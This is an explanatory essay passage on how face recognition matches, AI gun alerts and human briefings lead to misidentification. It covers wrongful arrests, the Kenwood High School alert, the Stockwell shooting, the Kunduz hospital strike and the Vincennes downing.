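On average, ten innocent people will score above the threshold. NIST gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*, where *m* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of people in the database. Here that chance is more than 99.99%. If the police searched a list of 1,000 wanted people instead, it would be about one in a thousand. The same software can therefore be very reliable when police in a van check a face against a short watchlist, but return many look-alikes when a detective searches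 a large database.

A police face database can hold more than ten million images. FACES, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across Florida, held more than 38.5 million in 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photographs, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a complaint that civil liberties lawyers filed in federal court. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of FACES would bring up 38 or 39 wrong images.

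The calculation is simplified. Police can set a stricter threshold, and NIST notes that a significant minority of search programs don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so testers have to measure their errors by running actual searches. Resemblance is also spread unevenly through a population. Identical twins can score as high as two pictures of one person, and siblings also score high.

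### How accurate the software is now

With a reasonable photograph, the best programs almost never miss. In a NIST test from March 2025, software searched 1.6 million mugshots for people photographed with webcams. The program in eleventh place ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches for people who were in the database, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In June 2026 Grother described placing his own 2004 portrait among pictures of 12 million other people and searching for it with ten programs. They ranked it first even when the search picture was a full profile from 2014 or a 2021 driving licence photo, though they failed with at least one other picture.

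Grother says face search will succeed every time if the police use a recent leading program, the person is in the database, the stored portrait isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is within limits. He adds caveats about twins and differences between groups. Detectives can choose the program and inspect the image, but they usually can't know whether an unknown offender is in the database.

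Security camera footage often fails to meet the quality condition. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best programs of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The miss rate fell from 24% to 3% for people filmed in a sports arena, and from 62% to 20% for news footage, where people's heads are often turned. These are large improvements, but the software searched for matches among only 480 people in the arena test and 935 in the news test.

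Bad pictures also cause false matches. Grother shows an example in which a picture of 32 by 24 pixels gets a high score when compared with a picture of a different person. False matches also become more frequent as the head turns away from the camera. A threshold that works well for portraits may therefore let through many look-alikes when the police search with a poor still.

Error rates differ between groups too. For one program in NIST's December 2025 results, searches for people who weren't in the database produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the database, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The test database held 94,115 women from East Asia, 27,994 from Eastern Europe and 10,675 from West Africa.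 If people are mostly mistaken for others from their own region, the differences in group size explain a small part of the first gap and none of the second.

False match rates differ between groups even in one-to-one comparisons, where database size has no effect. Grother presents results for one program that compared good-quality pictures of men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, it falsely matched pairs of men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs from the worst-affected group about once in 1,550. A system normally uses one threshold for everybody because it can't adjust the threshold to the person in the picture. For some groups, the earlier calculation would therefore produce many more than ten look-alikes.

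### The chance that the top candidate is the offender

None of these rates is the figure a detective wants, which is the chance that the person at the top of the list is the offender. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives it from three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the offender is in the database.
- *h* is the chance that, if so, the program ranks the offender first with a score above the threshold.
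- *f* is the chance that, when the program fails to do that, an innocent person takes first place with a score above the threshold.

Searches that find the offender make up *p* × *h* of the total. Those that put forward someone innocent make up (1 − *p* × *h*) × *f*. The chance that a reported top candidate is right is therefore

*p* × *h* / [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p* × *h*) × *f*].

In investigation mode there is no threshold, so the program always returns a top candidate. *f* is therefore 1, and the formula reduces to *p* × *h*. If *h* is 99.93%, as in the NIST test, the result is almost exactly *p*. When the offender has an even chance of being on file, the top candidate will be wrong about half the time, even though the program makes almost no mistakes about people who are on file.

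A threshold helps if the picture is good. In the table below, the column without a threshold uses NIST's 99.93%. The two columns with a threshold use invented rates: *h* = 95% and *f* = 10% for a good picture, *h* = 60% and *f* = 40% for a poor one.

| Chance that the offender is on file | Top candidate is right: no threshold, good picture | Threshold, good picture | Threshold, poor picture |
|---|---|---|---|
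| 90% | 90% | 98% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 52% |
| 10% | 10% | 51% | 14% |

Detectives seldom know *h* or *f* for a given picture, but they can often roughly estimate *p*. A local shoplifter is probably in a database that includes the state's driving licences. A fraudster who might have come from anywhere in the country may well be missing from a file of one state's mugshots. When *p* is low or the picture is bad, the detective needs other evidence that would look different if the candidate were an innocent look-alike.

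### Comparing the pictures again

Most detectives begin by comparing the two pictures by eye. This can rule a candidate out, for instance if one face has a scar or tattoo that the other lacks, but it can't do much to confirm a match. The software has searched perhaps millions of faces for the most similar, so even an innocent person at the top of the list will closely resemble the offender.

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, went to jail in July 2025 after such a comparison. A woman had used a fake military identity card to withdraw large sums from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and face recognition software produced Lipps's name from surveillance video. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge compared the result with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph,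 and appears to have done little else. Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota.

Lipps's bank records eventually cleared her by showing that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee while the fraud was taking place in Fargo. Her lawyer got them on request after she had spent months in custody, and she was released on 24 December. Living in another state wouldn't have been enough to clear her, since people who commit bank fraud travel, but it was a good reason to find out where she had been that day before seeking a warrant.

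Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, replied that prosecutors had reviewed the case and found enough evidence to charge her. "The system isn't perfect," he said. The investigation remained open, and prosecutors could refile the charges if new evidence appeared. The prosecutors' review was another human check, but it relied on the same resemblance unless they had evidence besides the comparison.

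Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, after a face recognition search they hadn't run themselves. In December 2019 a woman impersonated a customer at a bank branch in Maryland and withdrew cash. The bank's investigator sent a security camera image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the image through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial*. Nobody told the Maryland detectives who had run the search, which program was used or how many other candidates it had returned.

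In April 2020 one detective wrote in an email that he didn't know how the bank had identified Williams and would need "a separate verification". The ACLU (2026), which represents Williams, found no sign that anyone carried this out. A second detective compared the bank's pictures with her old arrest photographs, decided they showed the same woman, and noted that police in Oklahoma had arrested her in 2017 for writing bad cheques. In his application to the court, he wrote that the bank investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect" but didn't mention face recognition.

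Guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrant during an identity check in June 2021, when Williams was on a food delivery with her daughter. She spent six months in jail. In Maryland, an officer told her, "It's very obvious it's you," according to The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026). She had the same build, age and face shape as the woman in the pictures, but many of the women such a search might pick out would have them too.

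The detectives' file on her should have been a warning, since it listed a job in Oklahoma and old addresses in Ohio and Colorado but no contact with Maryland. Her public Facebook posts would have been stronger grounds for stopping the arrest, because Facebook had recorded her location in Oklahoma during the period of the fraud. Police in two other Maryland counties had also charged her, relying on the same unexplained search, so when Montgomery County dropped its case in October, she spent two more months in another county's jail.

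### A line-up built around the match

A witness seems to add new evidence to a software match, because she saw the offender herself. In a photo line-up, police show her the suspect's picture among several "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent. If police found an innocent suspect through, say, an anonymous tip, there is no particular reason he would look more like the offender than the fillers do.

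In a machine match, the software chooses the suspect for his resemblance to the offender, while the police choose the lineup fillers for their resemblance to the suspect. An innocent suspect will therefore tend to look more like the offender than the fillers do, and a witness who remembers the offender well may pick him for that reason.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose the match alone gives a 50% chance that the suspect is the offender, and witnesses pick the real offender 80% of the time when he is in the lineup. If they pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time, as they might with one from an ordinary tip, a pick raises the chance of guilt to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If the innocent suspect is a look-alike from a huge database and they pick him 70% of the time, a pick raises the chance only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%. A second witness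 who independently picks the same suspect raises that to 57%.

In April 2025 a man bought a car from a stranger in a grocery store car park and found out that it was stolen. Investigators at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida ran surveillance footage through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. They then showed a line-up to two witnesses, the buyer and his brother. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, in the magazine Reason, found no other investigative step on record.

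Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. A call to his employer before the arrest would probably have cleared him. Instead he was jailed for 33 days in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. The sheriff's office replied that it was "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor" and that its detectives use every available resource.

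Robert Dillon's case is the best documented of the four, though most of the detail comes from his own side. According to the complaint published by the ACLU of Florida, in November 2023 a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. A police officer photographed the security footage on the restaurant's computer screen. The face in those photographs was small, partly in shadow and turned to one side. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office apparently submitted the photographs to FACES, and the investigating officer recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features".

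The officer telephoned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Dillon denied everything, said he had never visited Jacksonville Beach, and described a surgical scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer answered that he was convinced. He then arranged a line-up for the restaurant's manager, who had been busy that night and hadn't followed the encounter. More than two months after the event, she said she was 100% sure of Dillon's photograph.

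The same manager had also told the officer that the man was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times before, which should have ended the case. Living far away is weak evidence of innocence in a bank fraud, but someone who lives 300 miles away is very unlikely to be a regular at a hamburger restaurant. If an innocent look-alike is 50 times as likely as the real offender to live that far away, the probability that the suspect is the offender falls from 53% after the line-up to about 2%.

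Two other facts pointed the same way, less strongly. The officer had asked for a search of number plate readers, which had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on or around the day of the incident. This is modest evidence, because cameras miss cars and people drive borrowed ones. The scar might have settled the matter if the picture had been sharp enough to show it. Older footage may have contained a better picture, since a regular customer would have appeared in it, but the complaint alleges that the officer never looked for any.

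A judge signed the arrest warrant in August 2024. The application cited the 93% match and presented the manager's choice as support for it. According to the complaint, it left out the distance, the regular customer, the denial, the scar and the plate readers. Like the reviewers at European Command in 1999, the judge checked a file that omitted earlier doubts. Dillon spent a night in jail and faced months of prosecution before the charges were dropped.

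The sheriff in Jacksonville, T.K. Waters, agrees that a match isn't enough. In 2025 he said about Dillon's case that he would probably kick a detective out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Early the next year, detectives from his own office jailed Richardson based on a match and a line-up.

The police in Jacksonville Beach also had a written rule that FACES results were "strictly investigative leads", but it didn't say what an officer had to find before asking for a warrant. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes filling this gap by removing the software's suggestion from the file and checking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. The line-up and the detective's comparison must be removed too, because neither would have involved this person without the match. On the published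 accounts, this would leave nothing against Lipps, Richardson or Dillon, and only some bad cheques in Oklahoma against Williams.

Courts and police have begun to accept the argument about line-ups. A federal court in Michigan wrote in 2025 that when a photo array includes a false match, the witness is likely to pick it. Detroit's police chief had conceded in 2023 that such a line-up can be tainted. Detroit and Indiana now restrict the use of such line-ups.

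### Known wrongful arrests and useful matches

By June 2026 the ACLU knew of at least 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after relying on an incorrect face recognition result. In more than half of the cases, a witness picked the look-alike from a line-up.

The number of people affected is unknown because the count includes only cases that became public, typically through lawsuits and news reports. Cases can take years to become public. Newspapers reported Porcha Woodruff's February 2023 arrest in Detroit within six months, but Christopher Gatlin's August 2021 arrest in St. Louis was not reported until January 2025, and Williams's took nearly five years. More arrests from 2024 and 2025 may therefore still become public. Some may never do so, since a defendant can hardly complain about a search that the police left out of the court papers. The police also dispute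 how much the software contributed to some of the arrests on the list, including Richardson's.

No one can calculate an error rate from the 15 either. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, but an error rate would require knowing how many searches led to an arrest and how many of those arrests were mistaken.

Police have better figures for the benefits of live scanning. The Western Australian trial led to 122 arrests, identified 146 registered sex offenders whom officers then spoke to, and located 10 people whose welfare was in doubt. One woman arrested at a shopping centre had been wanted on a warrant for 426 days. In Britain, live scanning contributed to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025, according to government figures that Eurasia Review cites. Many of these people were already wanted by name, so officers mainly had to confirm that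 they had stopped the right person.

There is less evidence on searches for unknown offenders. British police run more than 25,000 searches a month against the photographs in their national database, which suggests that detectives find them worthwhile. But that count doesn't measure how many searches produced the right name, or how many innocent people detectives investigated before they found it.

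## Passing an identification on: what briefings lose and add

The people who act on an identification often had no part in making it. The court that issued the warrant for Kimberlee Williams never learned that her name came from a face recognition search. Whenever one person passes an identification to another, the listener may not hear how sure the first person was, what the identification rested on, or when anyone last looked. A briefing can also lead officers to expect danger, and they may then see a threat in anything the suspect does. If the identification turns out to be wrong, the correction has to reach everyone who heard the identification, which the analyst's remark about the Minab school never did.

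Official investigators have reconstructed almost minute by minute how this happened at an American school in 2025, on the London Underground in 2005 and over an Afghan city in 2015. Only the school case involved AI.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a program called Omnilert to look for guns in security camera footage. When it flags a possible gun, trained safety staff examine the image and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel the alert. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

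On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends, holding a bag of crisps.

| Time | What happened | Who knew it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert | Nobody |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police look at the alert and cancel it | The three reviewers, and anyone who reads the cancellation |
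| 7:17 | The principal, who has not noticed the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | The same people |
| 7:23 | Police arrive, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon | The same people, but apparently not the arriving officers |

Allen told the television station WMAR that about eight police cars turned up, and that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him.

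The reviewers correctly cancelled the alert in two minutes at most, and any test of their accuracy would have counted the case as a success. But the alert also reached the police through the principal and the school's officer, and nobody on that route had to check with the reviewers. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the county police, so when the principal reported it, somebody on the police side had known for 11 minutes that it was false.

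Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the picture. Investigators thought that someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

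The number of recipients matters because any one of them could start a police response. At Kenwood, it took only one person missing the error, whereas at Mill Street four people all had to miss it before officers broke down the door. Suppose three of the 15 recipients are reviewers, and each of the other 12 has a one-in-1,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police. A thousand false alerts would then lead to about 12 needless calls, compared with about one if only one of those 12 received them.

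Omnilert has sent the county's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required anyone to notify the police. This figure doesn't measure errors, because an alert can correctly detect a gun that needs no response, such as an officer's own. But a principal who receives an unreviewed alert should expect that the police won't need to be notified, while someone told only that there is a person with a weapon has no reason to expect that.

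The inspector general's office found no racial bias in the software, which it said detects objects and does not take race into account. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen, who is Black, and his teammates had been white. His question is about the principal's decision, which a finding about the software doesn't cover.

The office recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use the Omnilert app so that they all see alerts in the same format. The school system had already told administrators to take concerns to its safety director or the director of schools. These changes are sensible, but most depend on a frightened person remembering the procedure. The investigators also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications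 once the police are involved, a problem that training principals will not solve.

### The surveillance before the Stockwell shooting

On 7 July 2005 suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system, and two weeks later the bombs in four more attacks failed to go off properly. Police found a gym card in the name of Hussain Osman in a rucksack from one of the failed attacks. Osman had given his address as 21 Scotia Road. Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, lived at number 17, and the two flats shared a front door with seven others.

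The Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC), then the police watchdog for England and Wales, traced the events of the next morning in *Stockwell One* (2007). The original plan hardly depended on identifying anybody, because officers would follow each person who left the building, stop them at a safe distance, and either arrest them or ask them about the flats. An innocent resident would have been alarmed, but would have gone to work after answering questions.

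Stopping a possible bomber required specialist firearms officers. Police requested them at 5:05 am, but when de Menezes left home at 9:33, they were still at or near a police station about two miles away. The IPCC could not find out why. Six people had already left the flats without being stopped. A conversation would have been enough to check de Menezes's identity, but the surveillance officers outside carried guns mainly for protection, so they followed him instead and tried to recognise a stranger from a distance, using photographs of Osman.

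| Time | What the surveillance officers saw or said | What commanders and firearms officers understood |
|---|---|---|
| 9:33 am | An officer in a van, who is urinating and cannot film, says it would be worth someone else having a look | A man has left the flats |
| 9:39 | The team leader thinks the man is a "good possible"; another officer cannot identify him | He is a possible match |
| 9:46 | The officers' evidence mentions no decision at this point | A note in the control room says the man is not identical and the team will withdraw |
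| From 9:47 | De Menezes gets off his bus and back on; one officer sees a likeness, another tells the team leader that he does not believe it is Osman | The commander hears "it is him" and that he is "very, very jumpy" |
| 9:59 | The team leader cannot give a percentage but thinks it is Osman; he does not mention the doubts | The team believes it is Osman |
| About 10:03 | An officer watching him enter Stockwell station still thinks "possibly" | The firearms team's leader hears that it is "definitely our man" |
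| 10:06 | Surveillance officers point him out on a train | Two firearms officers shoot him dead |

The commander, Cressida Dick, asked for a percentage, which she knew as a routine check in kidnap operations. The surveillance team's leader, whom the IPCC calls "James", considered it a ridiculous question. He said he had seen the man briefly at 9:39 and none of his team had managed a close look since. Two of them had doubts, but he reported only his own belief. The IPCC thought his answers still justified an armed stop, though it criticised him for leaving out the disagreement. Asking a divided team for one number didn't help. "Does anyone who has seen his face think it isn't him?" would have been easier to answer and more useful.

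The IPCC found no evidence that the surveillance team described de Menezes as twitchy at Brixton, but one officer had thought he looked wary on his walk to the first bus stop. The report of nervousness may have come from that earlier impression, repeated without mention of when it was formed. He returned to the bus because he had found the Underground station closed, and he telephoned a friend to say he would take the bus instead.

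Whether anyone called the identification definite remains in dispute. The surveillance officers all denied it, while the firearms officers said they had heard it. Each group had a reason to prefer its own version, and the control room had no equipment to record speech. The log entry of the officer who most doubted the identification is also suspect. It originally read that he believed the man was Osman, and someone later inserted the word "not". He said he must have corrected a slip.

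But the note from 9:46 and a running log typed by an officer in the control room both support the surveillance team. Every entry in the log calls de Menezes "U/I male", meaning unidentified. This correct status was projected on a screen in the room while the commander was hearing otherwise. The room held 20 to 30 other people and was so noisy that staff had to shout.

The firearms officers had by then attended two briefings. A tactical adviser told them to trust the intelligence because it was the best available, and said they might have to use unusual tactics. A detective described the bombers as "deadly and determined" and warned that they could wear devices that were hard to see. Both men felt they had a duty to the team to spell out the danger. They had good reason, because 52 people had died two weeks earlier and an officer who underestimated a real bomber might have got a trainload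 of people killed. But according to the IPCC, the risk assessments did not consider that officers might misidentify someone.

Dick then ordered the team to stop de Menezes from getting on the Underground. By "stop" she meant detain. The firearms team's leader took it to mean intercept and detain him if possible, but one of his officers understood that they had to stop the man "immediately and at any cost". On the train, a surveillance officer pointed at de Menezes, intending only to show which man they had been following.

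The two officers who shot de Menezes both described a bulky denim jacket, which the IPCC said was wrong. They may have seen what the briefing had led them to expect. But the firearms officers wrote their statements together 36 hours later, after legal advice, so the detail could also have come from faulty memory or a wish to justify the shooting. The IPCC's investigator thought a caution in the briefing might have made the team approach de Menezes more carefully. In November 2007 a jury convicted the police force of a health and safety offence and attached no personal blame to Dick.

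### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired 211 rounds at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) puts the death toll at 30. MSF later raised the figure to 42, including 14 of its staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016). The crew thought they were attacking an Afghan intelligence agency's compound about 400 metres away, which Afghan troops planned to retake from the Taliban.

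The military blacked out many of the times in its report, but the outline is clear.

| Time | What happened | Who knew where the hospital was |
|---|---|---|
| Days before | MSF gives its coordinates to several commands; the hospital has been in the US no-strike database since October 2014 | Several headquarters |
| 6:47 pm, 2 October | An officer emails the crew material showing the hospital, but the aircraft's data link fails and the email never arrives | Headquarters, but not the crew |
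| Overnight | The crew picks out the wrong compound, and American troops who cannot see it confirm the choice | The same |
| 2:07 am | A crew member radios the coordinates of the building in their sights; headquarters does not acknowledge them | Anyone at headquarters who compares the coordinates with the no-strike list |
| 2:08 | The crew opens fire | The same |
| 2:19 | MSF starts telephoning to say its hospital is under attack | The people who take the calls |
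| 2:33 | An officer tells the special operations headquarters that the aircraft is hitting the hospital | That headquarters |
| 2:38 | The crew receives an order to cease fire, a minute after its last round at the hospital | The crew still does not know |

The aircraft took off 69 minutes early because the troops on the ground needed support, and the crew left without the usual briefing or any charts of protected sites. The officer who emailed the missing material did not check that it had arrived or try the radio.

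The crew misidentified the target even though a controller on the ground had radioed the correct coordinates of the intelligence compound and the navigator had read them back without a mistake. The aircraft had moved to a more distant orbit to avoid a threat from the ground. Its sensors were less accurate from there, and they pointed at an empty field. The crew searched nearby, found a large compound about 300 metres away, and asked whether it was the target. They were told 15 seconds later that it was. The controller could not see the compound, and neither could his commander, who relied on what Afghan officers told him through an interpreter.

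The navigator reported nine men in the compound. The controller immediately replied that the Taliban held the compound, so the men were hostile. He had never seen the men and inferred that they were hostile from who he believed held the building, and it was the wrong building. Investigators found that this inference violated the command's tactical guidance.

The crew then nearly caught the error. When the aircraft moved overhead, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again and saw a different compound, which was the real target. He told the others and said he wanted to be certain before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy" and asked the people on the ground for a description. He told the controller that the coordinates had led to an open field, but not that they now led to another compound, so the people on the ground never learned that there were two candidates.

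The description that came back was of a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. Most of that would fit many Afghan compounds. The gate was more specific, but it matched the hospital, which had a covered gate on its north side. The intelligence compound's only vehicle gate was on the south. A crew member later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that they were looking at the right place.

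The order to fire was vague as well. The controller spoke of "softening" the target, and when the navigator asked what he meant, he said the commander wanted to destroy "targets of all opportunity". One crew member complained to the others that the controller was being very vague. The commander finally asked for the strike because he heard gunfire and believed that the Afghan convoy was pinned down near its objective. The convoy was in fact about nine kilometres from its objective and not under fire. Shortly before firing, the crew asked whether the target was the T-shaped building, and the controller said it was.

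The crew was careful to seek confirmation repeatedly, but always from someone who could not see the building. As with the circular checks before the Belgrade bombing, each answer made the crew more confident but gave them no new information.

According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the no-strike database had the hospital's correct location, but the crew had no ready access to the database. Access alone might not have helped, because the controller had passed the crew the correct coordinates of a different building, and looking those up would have shown no hospital. To find the hospital in the database, someone had to look up the position of the building in the crew's sights. The crew sent that position to headquarters less than a minute before opening fire, and nobody repeated it back.

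The attack stopped 19 minutes after MSF's first call. Officers were unsure at first who was firing. During the attack, somebody radioed the aircraft and got its coordinates. He then asked whether its fire had affected the Kunduz Trauma Center, which he described as a place to the south. The crew replied that all the effects were in and around the T-shaped building or its compound. They had now heard the hospital's name, but in a message that placed it somewhere else. The special operations headquarters telephoned the commander on the ground instead of ordering a ceasefire itself, and the controller passed the ceasefire order to the crew.

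### A briefing procedure

These cases suggest a fixed form for passing on an identification. The analyst at Mill Street wrote, "Possible match, Lund, 14 Mill Street." Under the procedure she would send four lines:

- Confidence: possible match, not confirmed.
- Source: one camera still compared with a photograph from an arrest six years ago. The address comes from the same arrest and nobody has checked it.
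- Last observation: no one has seen Lund since that arrest.
- Wrong if: someone else lives at number 14, or Lund was elsewhere during the robbery.

The inspector would repeat this back to the analyst, and the team leader would repeat it back to the inspector. If the analyst changed her mind, she would tell both of them and anyone they had told. The investigators recommended parts of this procedure but did not test it. Their reports can show that a message lacked a fact, but they can't show that the listener would have acted on that fact.

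A statement of confidence would have made the most difference at Stockwell. A few agreed words, such as "unidentified", "possible" and "confirmed", are probably safer than percentages, which can look more exact than they are, as the 93% match in Robert Dillon's case did. The sender should also report any disagreement, and nobody should be able to raise "possible" to "confirmed" without saying what new evidence justifies it. Dick might well have ordered an armed stop anyway, so the benefit would have depended on firearms officers approaching a "possible" differently from a confirmed bomber. It is hard to know whether they would have after those briefings.

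Naming the source would have helped at Kenwood and Kunduz. If the precinct had asked who saw the gun, it would have learned that it was a computer program, and the obvious next question would have been whether the safety staff had reviewed the alert. The evidence is somewhat stronger for Kunduz, where the gunship's crew never asked whether the controller could see the compound. The crew were already uneasy and had asked for clarification several times, so they would probably have used the answer.

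If the briefing had included the time of the last observation, which is easy to add, Dick would have known that at 9:59 the team leader was relying on a glimpse from 20 minutes earlier. But people who know that information is old may still act on it without waiting for something newer. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders set aside alerts about old information before the Minab strike.

Stating in advance what would disprove the identification is most relevant to Kunduz. A rule such as "If the coordinates fall on any other compound, this is the wrong one" would have made the sensor operator's discovery a reason to stop. Without one, the crew tried to resolve the discrepancy by using the description. This element is the least tested, since the investigators describe nobody doing anything like it. People in a hurry may also write down a condition that could never occur.

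The navigator at Kunduz repeated the right coordinates in an ordinary read-back, and the crew made its mistake afterwards. The receiver should therefore also report what he has found. If the navigator had read out the coordinates of the compound in his sights, the controller could have seen that they were hundreds of metres from the ones he had given. A rule that headquarters must repeat the final coordinates before anyone fires would also have left time to consult the no-strike list. The rule would need an exception for troops under heavy attack, who may not be able to wait, and the commander at Kunduz would have invoked it because he believed the convoy was under fire.

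At Stockwell, having the team's leader read back the order to "stop" de Menezes would not have revealed that some of his officers misunderstood it. He had understood it more or less as Dick intended, so he would have repeated it correctly. Everyone who may have to shoot needs to be told explicitly what the order means, preferably before they set off.

Cancellations should go to everyone who received the alert. Baltimore County was apparently doing this already, but the principal missed the message. Replacing the alert on the phone with the cancellation would have been better, because nobody could then have opened the picture without seeing it. The reviewers could also have told the police dispatcher, who would then have known at 7:17 that the report was about a cancelled alert. The news would have reached the officers in the cars, who may not have been on the recipient list. At Kunduz, a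 headquarters that heard a hospital was under fire needed the authority to order a pause at once and work out afterwards who was shooting. Even if the call had been an enemy trick, a pause of a few minutes would have been easy to reverse.

Making cancellations more powerful carries a risk, because reviewers can also cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who looks at the video and disagrees is a useful second check. Principals should be able to reopen an alert, provided that they speak to a reviewer and that anyone they call also hears about the cancellation. The value of this check depends on how often reviewers dismiss real guns. The inspector general's figure of fewer than 1% doesn't measure that, because it is the share of alerts that required a call to the police.

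## Deciding in seconds or minutes: four air-defence cases

The gunship's crew at Kunduz had time to ask for a description of the building and then ask more questions. Crews who defend a ship or a city against aircraft and missiles may have less than a minute to decide, and they can rarely see the target, so they have to judge it from radar and computer displays.

| Case | Time to decide | What the system showed | What the crew believed | What they could consult |
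|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | An aircraft climbing, with a code that any aircraft can send | A fighter was diving at the ship | The altitude on their consoles, an airline schedule, another warship |
| Patriot battery in Kuwait, 2003 | About a minute | An incoming missile | The same | An identification signal that failed, and a headquarters with sometimes poor links |
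| Flight 752, Tehran, 2020 | 43 seconds | An object approaching from the wrong direction | A cruise missile was coming | A coordination centre, which did not answer |
| Soviet early-warning centre, 1983 | A few minutes | Five missiles launched from the United States | The alarm was false | Colleagues watching satellite images, and ground radar that could not yet see a missile |

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

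On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing about 290 people.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the system's recording tapes to reconstruct the flight second by second. The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet. Its transponder, a radio that replies to radar signals with a code, was sending 6760 in a format called Mode III. Both civil and military aircraft can use Mode III, so the code was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove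 that the aircraft was one.

Accounts differ on whether Aegis identified the airliner, but the tapes indicate that the crew supplied the labels and that Aegis gave only measurements. It measured the height, speed and code correctly. One operator entered the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for anything coming out of Iran. Another then tagged it on a large screen as an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. The crew overlooked measurements that should have made them doubt their identification. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this. The tapes instead support Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote when he endorsed the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a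 type of aircraft.

The F-14 label probably came from a badly aimed query. An operator used a separate device to read transponder codes from a chosen area, and left it pointing near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there may have answered. The operator saw a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s and announced it, but Aegis never recorded that code for the airliner.

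The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots was throwing books and loose equipment around the control room. In the last half minute, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending, although the console in front of him showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a scenario unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. The investigators also allowed that he might have read out the range, which was falling, and that listeners took it for the altitude. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but they may not have reached that view independently. One man later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, a height the airliner passed through 33 seconds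 after the missile hit it.

Rogers's adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on his own console, but passed on the report of a descent without looking. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought this report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought that unlikely, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield and ignored warnings, and was heading for his ship. Rogers named the descent as one of many reasons for firing, and nobody can say what he would have done without that report.

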